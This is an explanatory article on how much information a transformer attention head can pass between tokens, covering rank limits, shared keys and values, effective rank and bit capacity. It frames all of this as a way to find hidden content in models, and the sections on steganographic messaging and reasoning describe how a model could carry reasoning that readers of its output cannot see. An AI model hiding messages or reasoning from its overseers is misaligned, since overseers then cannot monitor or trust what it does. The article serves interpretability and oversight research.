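# How much information an attention head can carry, and what that means for finding hidden content in language models

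## How an attention head moves information between tokens

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. It takes information the model holds at one place in a text and adds it to what the model holds at another. Heads are the only parts of a standard transformer that do this, and each one usually passes only 64 or 128 numbers between vectors that may be thousands of numbers long. This limit is relevant to the AI safety question of whether a model can carry content, or reason with it, where someone reading the output would not see it.

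### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The same word can be split in different ways. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

The model looks each token up in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers, to which many designs add a second vector for the token's position. Then come the layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Each of these reads the current vector at a position and adds its own output to it. So after $\ell$ blocks the vector is the original one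 plus everything that any layer has added since:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has one such vector, whose length, $d_{model}$, was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and can reach the tens of thousands in large models. After the final layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

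(Each layer also rescales the vector before reading it, a step with the name of layer normalisation. For a fixed input this is close to a linear operation, so most of the literature folds it into the neighbouring matrices and leaves it out of the equations.)

Jurafsky and Martin note that attention is the only component with input from other tokens. An MLP applies the same function to every position separately, so the MLP at the tenth token has no access to the ninth. The lookup at the bottom and the prediction step at the top also work position by position. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers, which goes straight from a token's vector to a prediction, can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLPs would not let it use the rest of the sentence.

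### The equation of a head

Here is what one head adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and has $d_{model}$ numbers. The value matrix $W_V$ reduces it to a value vector of only $d_{head}$ numbers, usually 64 or 128. The weight $A_{ij}$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. For a given $i$, the weights add up to 1. The head sums the weighted value vectors, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result back to $d_{model}$ numbers so that the head can add it to the residual stream. The sum includes position $i$ and earlier positions, but excludes later ones because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it.

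A layer has several heads, which work in parallel and simply add their outputs together.

The weights come from two further matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ makes a short vector from the position that is reading, and the key matrix $W_K$ makes one from each position it might read. Their dot product is a score for how well the two match:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

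The first formula, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that a head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices form the QK path, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices form the OV path, which determines what the head copies from there and where in the residual stream it writes the result. To separate the two, they suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run each head is a linear map, so doubling $x_j$ doubles what arrives from position $j$.

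The separation between the QK and OV paths causes errors that can be seen in small models. Suppose a single head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", the QK path directs attention back to "keep", and the OV path copies information from it. The current word can affect how much is copied, but not what is copied. The head therefore raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places, and the model gives too much weight to "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

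The two paths also differ in how easily people can read them. An attention pattern is a grid of weights that anyone can plot, while the OV path carries a dense vector whose coordinates have no obvious meaning. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example from a conventional 12-layer model that continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin translated each component's output into the vocabulary items it favoured. The MLP outputs favoured recognisable groups, such as superlatives, and words like "hell" and "dead". The attention heads favoured an incoherent mix of items in which "worst" ranked below 44,000th. This is one prompt in one small model, and Oskin argues that the vocabulary is the wrong place to look for what a head carries. Still, anyone looking for hidden content can see where a head attends more easily than what it carries.

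### A head small enough to work by hand

Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates and the head has one value coordinate. Let $W_V = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, so that a token's value is the sum of its first and third coordinates. Let $W_O$ be the column $(0, 0, 0, 2)$, so that the head doubles the weighted sum of the values and writes the result into the fourth coordinate. The reading token attends to two source tokens, A and B, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and gives itself zero weight.

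| Source token | Residual stream | Value | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 5, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| B | (1, 7, −2, 0) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The weighted values sum to 2, and $W_O$ maps that to (0, 0, 0, 4). The head adds this to the reading token's vector, so if the vector was (0, 1, 3, 0), it becomes (0, 1, 3, 4).

The two source tokens held eight numbers between them, but the reading token received only one, a 4. The head multiplied the second coordinate by zero, so changing the 5 at token A to 500 would not have affected the result. The head added the first and third coordinates together, so a token holding (0, 5, 3, 0) would have been indistinguishable from A. It also combined the two tokens in a weighted average, so values of 2 and 2 would have given the same result as 3 and −1.

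This assumes the attention weights are fixed. But A's key might well depend on the second coordinate. Changing 5 to 500 would then change how much attention A gets, which would change the output through the QK path. Another head in the same layer might also copy the coordinate that this head drops.

A real head passes on $d_{head}$ values rather than one, so it can carry at most $d_{head}$ independent directions. The heads in a layer can carry more together. Each layer of the original transformer had eight heads of width 64, for a total of 512, which is the full width of its residual stream.

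### Features and how researchers look for them

In the toy example, each coordinate could have stood for one fact about the token, but this is rarely true in trained models. Researchers instead describe these models in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input (the text is French, the subject is plural) that the model represents as a direction in its activations, the internal numbers it computes for a given input. The dot product of the activation with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that turning a feature up or down changes what the model does.

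A vector of four numbers has room for four directions at right angles. It can hold more than four features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but it stored extra ones along overlapping directions when each feature was usually absent. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active. Rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step at the output of these networks could filter out the faint errors. Purely linear networks on the same kind of task never stored more features than they had dimensions.

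Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which superposition would explain. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can behave this way for other reasons, even when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own, and they still call superposition in large models a hypothesis.

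A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a model's activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe on token A could read the 5 in the second coordinate with perfect accuracy, even though the toy head does not use that 5.

Finding out what the model uses requires interfering with it. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the activation from a different input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) illustrate patching with a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first block's feed-forward module with the output from a run on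 a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. Patching only the second block or only the third in the same way also changed the answer.

### Three kinds of hidden content

"Hidden" can mean several things here, and the width of an attention head bears on them differently.

**Internal transfer** is the movement of information between positions in a model's activations without that information being readable in the text, much as a person might add up a bill in their head and say only the total. Every transformer does this constantly in normal operation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) follows an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continued with "Sally".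 Attention heads first wrote a feature meaning roughly "the last token was Aunt" onto the first "Sally". Heads at the second "Aunt" then used features marking the name of an aunt or uncle to find "Sally", and copied it forward. When the researchers removed that marking from the keys of the heads involved, the model offered generic aunts' names instead. The model had therefore relied on an annotation on "Sally" that a reader could not have found in the sentence.

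In **steganographic messaging**, the model already has the message and only needs to place it in the text. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes steganography as the practice of hiding information within seemingly benign text. For example, a remark about the weather on a holiday postcard can mean, by prior agreement with a friend, that the parcel has arrived.

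Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, define **steganographic reasoning** as using a scratchpad to reason about one topic while the text appears to reason about another. An everyday example would be a shopkeeper who disguises accounts as a garden diary and works out each day's entry from the one before. This reliance on earlier entries separates it from messaging, where no computation runs through the disguised text. They also distinguish it from reasoning in an illegible code with no attempt to look innocent. They report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

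The two textual kinds also depend on attention. A model that uses its own text as working memory has to read earlier tokens back, and attention heads do most of that reading. But internal transfer happens entirely through the OV path, so a limit on that path would affect it most.

A head's narrow path could make hidden content harder to carry, easier to find, or neither. The toy head carries only one number out of eight, which suggests a severe limit that leaves little room for hidden content and few places for an investigator to search. But a layer's heads can together be as wide as the residual stream they read from, superposition may let a few dimensions serve many features, and hidden content can be as short as a yes or a no.

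## What the low rank of the OV path lets through and what it blocks

When a head copies from a token, the output matrix $W_O$ cannot restore what the value matrix $W_V$ has dropped. So although the product $W_O W_V$ is a large square matrix, its rank, meaning the number of independent directions it can pass on, is small:

$$\operatorname{rank}(W_O W_V) \le \min\big(\operatorname{rank} W_O,\ \operatorname{rank} W_V\big) \le d_{head}$$

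In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), each head can pass on at most 64 directions out of 768. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024), the limit is 128 out of 4,096.

### The directions a head cannot copy

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. For $W_O W_V$ this set has at least $d_{model} - d_{head}$ dimensions, which comes to 704 in GPT-2 small and 3,968 in Llama-3.1-8B. If $n$ is any vector in the null space, adding it to the source token makes no difference to the copy:

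$$W_O W_V (x_j + n) = W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The toy head in the previous section has $W_V = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, so its null space has three dimensions. Two are the second and fourth coordinates. The third is the direction (1, 0, −1, 0), which raises the first coordinate and lowers the third by the same amount, so the head computes the same value for (2, 5, 1, 0) and (0, 5, 3, 0). In a trained model, most directions in the null space combine several coordinates in this way, and no single coordinate lies inside it.

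On average, a fraction $d_{head}/d_{model}$ of a random direction's squared length lies in the part of the space that a head reads. This fraction is 1/12 for GPT-2 small and 1/32 for Llama-3.1-8B. So a head probably gets a faint version of a great many features, and a strong version of the few that training has lined up with $W_V$. A Llama head would pass 128 features and block 3,968 others only if every feature lay either entirely inside the null space or at right angles to it. No head can distinguish two states of a token that differ only by a vector in its null space.

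(Layer normalisation adds a small leak. A large change along an ignored direction makes the token's vector longer, and the rescaling step then shrinks everything else in it, including what the head does read. The change therefore reaches the head as a smaller value vector. It still arrives through the value vector, so it does not affect the counts below.)

A head's output is limited in the same way, because at every position and on every input it lies in the span of the $d_{head}$ columns of $W_O$.

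### Everything one token can pass to another

A full count has to include the attention weights, which also depend on the source. Pick a destination $i$ and an earlier source $j$, and hold the rest of the text's activations fixed. Write $v_j = W_V x_j$ for the value vector and $s_{ij}$ for the attention score. Let $B$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ik}}$ over all the other tokens $k$, and let $m$ be the weighted average of their value vectors. Then the head's output is

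$$\text{out}_i = W_O\big[\alpha\, v_j + (1-\alpha)\, m\big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + B}$$

Neither $m$ nor $B$ depends on the source, so the vector $x_j$ enters only through $v_j$, which is $d_{head}$ numbers, and $s_{ij}$, which is one number. One token's effect on another through a single head therefore depends on at most $d_{head} + 1$ numbers, which is 65 in GPT-2 small and 129 in Llama-3.1-8B.

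Even with the extra number, the output lies in a space of $d_{head}$ dimensions, and one output alone is not enough to work out $v_j$ and $\alpha$ separately. The count also covers only one destination. Another destination has a different query, so the same key gives a different score. Across all later positions, a source token acts through its whole value vector and its whole key vector, or $2d_{head}$ numbers per head.

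A token's attention score can carry information even when its value vector carries none. Suppose a head has one value coordinate and attends to two tokens. Token $j$ has a value of 0, so the OV path copies nothing from it, and the other token has a value of 10. Token $j$ also holds a yes or a no in a direction that $W_V$ ignores but the key matrix reads. If a no gives the two tokens equal scores, each gets half the attention and the weighted sum is 5. If a yes raises $j$'s score until it takes 90% of the attention, the sum is 1. The destination receives a different number for each answer, and later layers can use the difference. A record of only what the head copied from $j$ would show zero in both cases.

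This second route is narrow. For one head and one destination it can only slide the output along the straight line between $v_j$ and $m$, and it does nothing at all if those two are equal. (Some recent models loosen this slightly. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each head has a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax. Its attention weights can then add up to less than 1, even to nearly 0, so a token's score also affects how much the head writes in total.)

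### Adding up the heads in a layer

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each with its own value matrix. Stacked on top of one another, the 12 matrices have $12 \times 64 = 768$ rows, as many as the residual stream has coordinates. The stack can therefore have full rank, in which case every direction at the source is visible to at least one head. If all 12 heads at position $i$ gave their full attention to token $j$, the layer would add

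$$\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h W_V^h\Big)\, x_j$$

to position $i$, and the matrix in brackets can have rank 768. In principle, then, a layer can copy a token's vector complete. The price is that no head at that position reads anything else.

Most newer models cannot do this because their heads share keys and values. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which becomes very large for long texts, and sharing makes it smaller. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own query matrix, but a group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix.

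*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, lists 32 attention heads, 8 shared key/value heads and a model dimension of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing 4,096 by 32 gives a head width of 128, which matches a configuration file on Hugging Face and the figure in *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient attention. So a layer reads at most $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ value coordinates from each token, and at least 3,072 independent directions at the source have no effect on any of the 32 heads' OV paths.

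The scores add little to this. Each of the 32 heads has its own, so everything that one token can pass to one later token in one layer fits into $1{,}024 + 32 = 1{,}056$ numbers. (The same sum for GPT-2 small gives 780, which is more than the 768 numbers the token holds and so is no limit at all.)

Meta kept the same 8 key/value heads in its larger models, but their residual streams are two and four times as wide, so a layer can copy a proportionally smaller share of each token's residual stream.

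| Model | Residual stream | Value coordinates read per token, per layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 × 64 = 768 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 6.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 512 | 7.1% |

Grouped-query attention limits what a layer can read more than what it can write. Each of the 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B keeps its own part of $W_O$, and two heads that share a value matrix can deliver different values by attending to different tokens. Over a whole text, the layer's outputs can still span all 4,096 dimensions.

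Sharing keys and values between heads also makes it harder to experiment on a single head. *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on the parameters of individual heads, had to slice the weights differently for each model family. Every head in Llama-2-13B has its own keys and values, so its parameters are easy to separate, but in Llama-3.1-8B four heads share each value matrix, so changing one matrix changes what all four copy.

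### One small vector for all heads

DeepSeek-V3, the last row of the table, goes further with a design called latent attention. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer first compresses a token's 7,168 numbers into a latent vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers. Every head then builds its keys and values from that vector:

$$c_j = W_D\, x_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\, c_j, \qquad k_j^h = \big[\,W_{UK}^h\, c_j\ ;\ k_j^R\,\big]$$

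The last piece, $k_j^R$, is a separate key of 64 numbers that all heads share and that helps them to attend by position.

The model has 128 heads of width 128 in each layer, but all 16,384 of their value coordinates are linear functions of the same 512 numbers. At least 6,656 of the 7,168 dimensions of the residual stream at the source therefore have no effect on any value vector in the layer. Adding up the ranks of the heads misses this limit, because the total of 16,384 is more than twice the width of the residual stream. With keys included, a token influences all later positions through at most $512 + 64 = 576$ numbers per layer, about 8% of the residual stream's width.

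DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention with separate keys and values. If so, a layer can work about as well while reading only a small part of each token.

Heads in DeepSeek's 2026 models read even less. In *DeepSeek-V4*, all heads share a single vector of 512 numbers as both key and value, and for older text each vector covers several tokens. Most layers alternate between one vector for every 4 tokens, an average of 128 numbers per token, and one for every 128 tokens, an average of only 4. The heads can also read an uncompressed vector for each of the most recent 128 tokens.

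Designers have also started to share keys and values between layers. In Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, later layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer instead of computing their own (Raschka, *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which the upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. Each of these layers uses its own residual stream only for the keys and values of nearby tokens. The purpose was to reduce cost, and the paper reports a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token for the entire model.

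As a side effect, a token cannot directly read a result that the upper half of that model computed thousands of positions earlier and did not express in the text. The result could reach that token only in short hops between nearby tokens, through the upper layers.

In a model without this kind of sharing, the limit on one layer is much less severe than it looks, because later layers can move information that it leaves behind. A direction that one layer doesn't read stays in the source token's residual stream. The next layer has a different value matrix, which may read that direction, and the MLP in between can rewrite a fact from an unread direction into a direction that later heads read. Across its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B can read up to 32,768 value coordinates from each token, eight times the width of its residual stream.

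### How many directions trained models use

These counts are upper limits, and a trained model may use less. One reason is that weights have no effect on a token if its activations have no component in the directions those weights read from, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the available space the models use. They recorded 10 million activation vectors at each of three kinds of site: the combined output of the heads in a layer, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. They subtracted the mean and applied a singular value decomposition. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_k$, which measures how widely the activations spread along it.

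Counting the nonzero singular values would give the ordinary rank, but in real data almost none are exactly zero. Wang and colleagues instead used the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the spread is distributed:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The sum in the exponent is the entropy of the $p_k$. If four singular values are all equal, the effective rank is exactly 4. If they are 8, 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary rank is 3 but the effective rank is about 1.9, because one direction dominates. This measure gives fairly high weight to weak directions. Many analyses use squared singular values, which correspond to variance and would give an effective rank of about 1.2 here.

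Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 2,523 out of 4,096 in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and 515 out of 768 in GPT-2's middle layer. Five repeats of the Llama measurement on different text gave nearly the same number.

(The Llama figure is larger than the 1,024 value coordinates that a layer can read from one token. There is no contradiction, since it describes the layer's outputs over millions of positions, where heads that share a value matrix were often attending to different tokens.)

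Wang and colleagues also tested how many of these directions the model needs. They deleted the attention output at that layer, then restored it one direction at a time, starting with the largest singular values. Restoring 39.1% of the directions, about 1,600, recovered over 99% of the lost performance. The same recovery required 95.3% of the directions for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

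For most purposes, this is good evidence that attention writes into a smaller space than the architecture allows. It is weaker evidence that the remaining space is empty, which matters in a search for hidden content, because both measurements average over ordinary text. If a model used a direction on only one token in a million, the spread along that direction would be about a thousandth of the activation's size on that token, and the effect on the average loss would be negligible, so the direction would look unused.

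Where does the collapse come from? The combined output is $O = Z W_O$, where $Z$ holds the results of all the heads side by side, before the output matrix. The variance of the output along any unit direction $e$ then splits into two factors:

$$\operatorname{Var}(O e) = \operatorname{Var}(Z \hat v)\cdot \lVert v \rVert^2, \qquad v = W_O e,\quad \hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

The first factor is how much the heads' results, $Z$, vary in the matching direction, and the second is how much $W_O$ amplifies or suppresses that variation. The output mostly followed $Z$ along the strongest directions, while $W_O$ caused most of the drop along the weakest ones. So the heads together produce more varied values than the layer writes.

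Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the heads' output directions overlap. Each head can write into $d_{head}$ dimensions, and the dimensions add up to $d_{model}$ only if no two heads use the same ones:

$$\dim\Big(\bigcup_i \operatorname{span}(O_i)\Big) \le \sum_i \dim\big(\operatorname{span}(O_i)\big) = n_{heads}\cdot d_{head} = d_{model}$$

The inequality shows that overlap would lower the rank, but not that overlap is the cause. The paper offers overlap as an intuitive explanation. It can rule out one alternative, shared keys and values, because the effect appears in models with and without grouped-query attention.

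The attention output does not always have a lower effective rank than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of 2,410 on computer code, while the residual stream had 2,000. The attention output also had the higher effective rank in Qwen3-4B on general text. In both cases, the MLP output's effective rank was well above the attention output's.

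The finding can help researchers study what attention layers carry. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On attention outputs, many of these features are dead, meaning they never activate in 10 million tokens. Wang and colleagues initialised the features within the subspace that the layer uses most. In an autoencoder with a million features, this change and a different optimiser together cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. They found a strong correlation between low effective rank and dead features, but did not establish the mechanism.

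### Rank and the number of facts a layer can store

Rank also limits what attention layers can memorise. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) studies this for facts with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Astrid, born in, Singapore". The layer receives the subject and predicate and has to predict the object.

Wong arranged each set of facts as a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, and used the rank of that table as a measure of its size. The rank is smaller than the number of facts whenever the facts have patterns in common. One example has eight facts but a rank of only 5, partly because two of its three people live in the country where they were born. An attention layer's predictions form a table of the same shape, so the two ranks can be compared. Wong proved an upper limit for the layer and argued for a likely lower one:

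$$d_{model} + n_{heads}\, d_{vo} \;\lesssim\; \operatorname{rank}(L) \;\le\; d_{model} + n_{heads}\, d_{vo}\, |\mathcal{Q}|$$

Here $d_{vo}$ is the width of the value and output matrices, which Wong allows to differ from the width of the queries and keys, and $|\mathcal{Q}|$ is the number of predicates. The lower limit assumes that training keeps the heads' contributions from overlapping, but the results of Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this in large models. The upper limit includes the number of predicates because the attention weights can change with each predicate, so the same OV matrix can give different answers to "born in" and "lives in".

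The width of the queries and keys appears in neither limit. In Wong's account, the OV path holds the content of the facts, while the QK path only selects which parts apply. Wong's experiments agreed with this, at least at a tiny scale, using layers with at most four heads and six dimensions trained on databases of up to 200 facts. For a given number of parameters, layers with wider values and narrower queries and keys memorised more.

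But layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 also learned databases with a rank of around 80, because a layer only has to give the correct answer the highest score, not reproduce the table exactly. For example, if $n$ points are spread around a circle and the score between any two is their dot product, each point scores highest with itself. The full table of scores has rank 2, yet taking the highest score in each row gives $n$ different answers. When Wong required the layer to give the correct answer a probability of at least 95%, layers could only learn databases with about one to two times their own rank.

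Hidden messages can also be encoded as points on a circle, so two dimensions are enough to distinguish any number of them, provided that the network can compute precisely enough to keep neighbouring points apart. A limit on rank therefore does not, on its own, limit how many different messages a head can communicate.

Storing facts in the weights is different from transmitting information between tokens, so a capacity for one should not be quoted as a capacity for the other. Wong's facts are in the matrices before the model reads any text, and their number is a total over every question anyone could ask. In a single run, a head transmits information about the current text from one position to another. To answer "Astrid, born in", the head only needs to pass on which person the question is about. If the database has 100 people, that is a choice among 100, however many facts the layer has stored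 about each. Storage and transmission can work together, since a model that has learned a large table in training could send a short signal from one token to another and have the later layers look up the rest.

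## How many bits one head can carry

Rank counts directions, but the length of a hidden message is measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, so $b$ bits can single out one of $2^b$ messages. The number of directions does not determine the number of bits. Two directions can distinguish any number of messages if the network is precise enough, as with the points on a circle in the previous section. But 128 coordinates carry only one bit in total if they always take one fixed pattern for yes and another for no.

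The number of bits a head can carry depends on how finely the later layers can distinguish one value vector from another. Estimates for a head of width 128 range from about 20 bits to 2,048, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about those layers.

### The ceiling set by the number format

Models such as Llama-3.1-8B usually store each activation as a 16-bit number, so a value vector has room for

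$$128 \times 16 = 2{,}048 \text{ bits.}$$

Counting the attention score as one more 16-bit number raises this to 2,064. (The head's result at the destination is also 128 numbers long. If the model rounds these to 16 bits too, then 2,048 bits have to cover everything the head brings in, from however many tokens.)

A head could reach this ceiling only if it used every bit pattern equally often and later layers could tell all the patterns apart. Neither is realistic. The usual format, bfloat16, uses 8 of its 16 bits for an exponent, so that it can represent sizes from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$. Suppose a head's values lie between 1/16 and 4 in size, and can be positive or negative. Only 1,536 of the 65,536 patterns fall in that range, which leaves 10.6 bits per coordinate, or about 1,355 for the head. To use all of those bits, later layers would have to respond differently to 1 and to 1.0078,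 the next value bfloat16 can represent, and do so with this precision in all 128 coordinates at once.

### A noisy channel

A communications engineer would treat each coordinate as a channel that adds noise to whatever the sender puts in. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent in each coordinate, Claude Shannon's formula gives the most that $d$ coordinates can carry reliably:

$$C = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

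Here $S$ is the variance of the signal and $N$ is the variance of the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, each coordinate carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, so the head carries 128 bits.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits per coordinate | Bits for 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 128 |
| 15 | 2 | 256 |
| 255 | 4 | 512 |

Getting 16 bits out of each coordinate would take a ratio of more than four billion.

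The ratio of 3 is only an example, and it isn't obvious what counts as noise. A transformer computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, points out that it is hard to give "information" a practical meaning in a network with no randomness. It probably makes most sense to define noise as everything in the value vector that is irrelevant to a particular receiver. The same vector can then have a high ratio for one receiver and a low one for another.

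Shannon's formula also assumes the best possible code over many transmissions. A head sends only one vector, so it would carry somewhat fewer bits than the formula gives.

Still, the formula shows why width matters, even though rank does not limit the number of bits. In the 128-bit example, the total variance of the signal is 384 times the noise variance of one coordinate. Putting all of that signal into a single coordinate would give only $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 385$, or 4.3 bits. The number of bits grows in proportion to the number of directions, but only logarithmically with the precision in each direction. Packing a huge number of messages onto a circle would therefore take a very strong signal or almost no noise.

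### Interference inside the OV path

Much of the noise probably comes from other features. If a model stores features along random directions in $d$ dimensions, the dot product of any two is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. That size is about 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream and 0.09 in the 128 dimensions of a value vector. So a head's value matrix makes the overlaps between features nearly six times as large, if it treats all features alike.

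Consider a receiver that wants to know whether one feature is present. It takes the dot product of the value vector with that feature's direction, which would be 1 if the feature were present alone and 0 if nothing were, and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. Now suppose that $k$ other features are active, also with strength 1. Their overlaps partly cancel, and what remains has a typical size of

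$$\sqrt{k/128}$$

For ten other features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the threshold is only 1.8 standard deviations away and the receiver gets the answer wrong about 3.7% of the time. In the full residual stream, the same ten features would cause interference with a standard deviation of only 0.05, and errors would be extremely rare.

An error rate of 3.7% may be tolerable for a single question. It is hopeless for finding out which features are active from a long list, because a small chance of a false alarm applies to every feature on the list:

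| Other active features | Typical interference | Error rate per feature | False alarms among 1,000 inactive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 10% | 103 |

With ten features active, the receiver would report about 37 that are not there. The readout is only dependable with two or three active features. Naming two features out of 1,000 takes 19 bits and naming three takes 27, so this is by far the lowest of the estimates. (Naming ten would take 78 bits, if the receiver could recover them.)

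A trained model can do better than this. Training can place features that often occur together at right angles, and the value matrix can shrink features the head doesn't use. A receiver could also recover a longer list if, instead of applying a separate threshold to each feature, it searched for the set of features that best explains all 128 coordinates together, though this would need much more computation.

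Treating the overlaps as random noise is also too optimistic, because they are fixed once training ends. If two features overlap by 0.2, they do so on every input, so the errors don't average out over many inputs and the receiver misreads the same combinations every time.

### How much text one vector can hold

Everything so far has been arithmetic. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the related question of how much text a language model can recover from one vector.

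For each text, they trained a separate vector by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the model predict the text as well as possible. The vector went in front of the text, where a token's embedding would normally go, and the model's weights stayed frozen. They counted a text length as recoverable if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, each from the vector and the correct tokens before it.

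Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. A much smaller model, Pythia-160M, managed 80.

Counting tokens exaggerates what the vector contributes, because a language model can guess a good part of any English text without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also computed the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text:

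$$\text{gain} = \sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid \text{vector}, t_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

To check that the model was not simply remembering books from its training data, they also used fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024. As a further control they used random sequences of words, which a model can hardly predict at all. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Text | Longest recovered text, in tokens | Average information gain, in bits |
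|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

Random words halved the number of tokens but hardly changed the number of bits, which is good evidence that the vector's limit is in bits. However, the Pythia models fit this pattern less well, gaining noticeably more bits on random words than on books.

The vector has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or nominally 65,536 bits. Llama-3.1-8B used about 7% of that, or 1.2 bits per coordinate. In Shannon's formula, that rate corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.

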